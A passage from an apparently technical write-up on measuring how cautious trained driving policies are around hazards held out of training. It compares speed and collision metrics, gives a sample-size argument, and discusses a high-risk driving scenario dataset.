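| Risk target: better perception | 8.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.8 m | 8 |
| Risk target: indiscriminate braking | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 0.8 m | 8 |
| Risk target: caution for familiar hazards only | 7.2 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 0.8 m | 18 |

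Three of the four results for the risk target have the same collision rate, so counting crashes could not distinguish those three. A cautious policy slows from 9.7 to 7.5 m/s when the barrier is missing and gives the cyclist more room. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², the lower speed shortens its stopping distance from 12.7 m to 8.4 m.

The policy with better perception approaches as fast as before but avoids more collisions because it responds sooner once the cyclist starts to swing out. The policy that brakes indiscriminately also slows for the cyclist behind the barrier, so it has probably learned to slow for cyclists or parked cars in general. The policy in the last row has learned to be careful around merging cars but not around the cyclist.

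The difference in speed between the lookalike and the held-out hazard measures caution. It is 2.2 m/s for the cautious policy and 0.2 m/s for the policy with the colour target, so the risk target accounts for about 2.0 m/s. If the colour target had produced the same slowing, the additional training signal would explain it, whatever its content. A fourth version, trained on extra avoidance demonstrations instead of a second target, could show whether broader data increases caution as much.

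Measuring speeds also requires fewer tests than counting collisions. Suppose the researchers train each version five times from different random starting values, and this speed difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s. The comparison between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.25 m/s, so an effect of 2.0 m/s would be about eight times the standard error. With 100 scenes for each version, a fall from 18 collisions to 8 would be only about twice its standard error, even ignoring differences between training runs.

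Real recordings could supply some of the held-out hazards. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 31,398 risky events from 20 datasets, including 1,036 near-collisions. The events come from motorways, junctions and roundabouts, so a researcher could, for instance, exclude all roundabout conflicts from training. The dataset provides vehicle paths and text rather than camera images, so it suits policies that receive positions directly.

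The dataset from Huang and colleagues would not be sufficient on its own, because they selected events in which hard braking, hard acceleration or a lane change increased the risk. Their criteria would probably exclude scenes with a cyclist who has not yet swung out or a driver who has already eased off the accelerator. Their filters also discard routine driving, where a researcher would look for harmless scenes that resemble dangerous ones.
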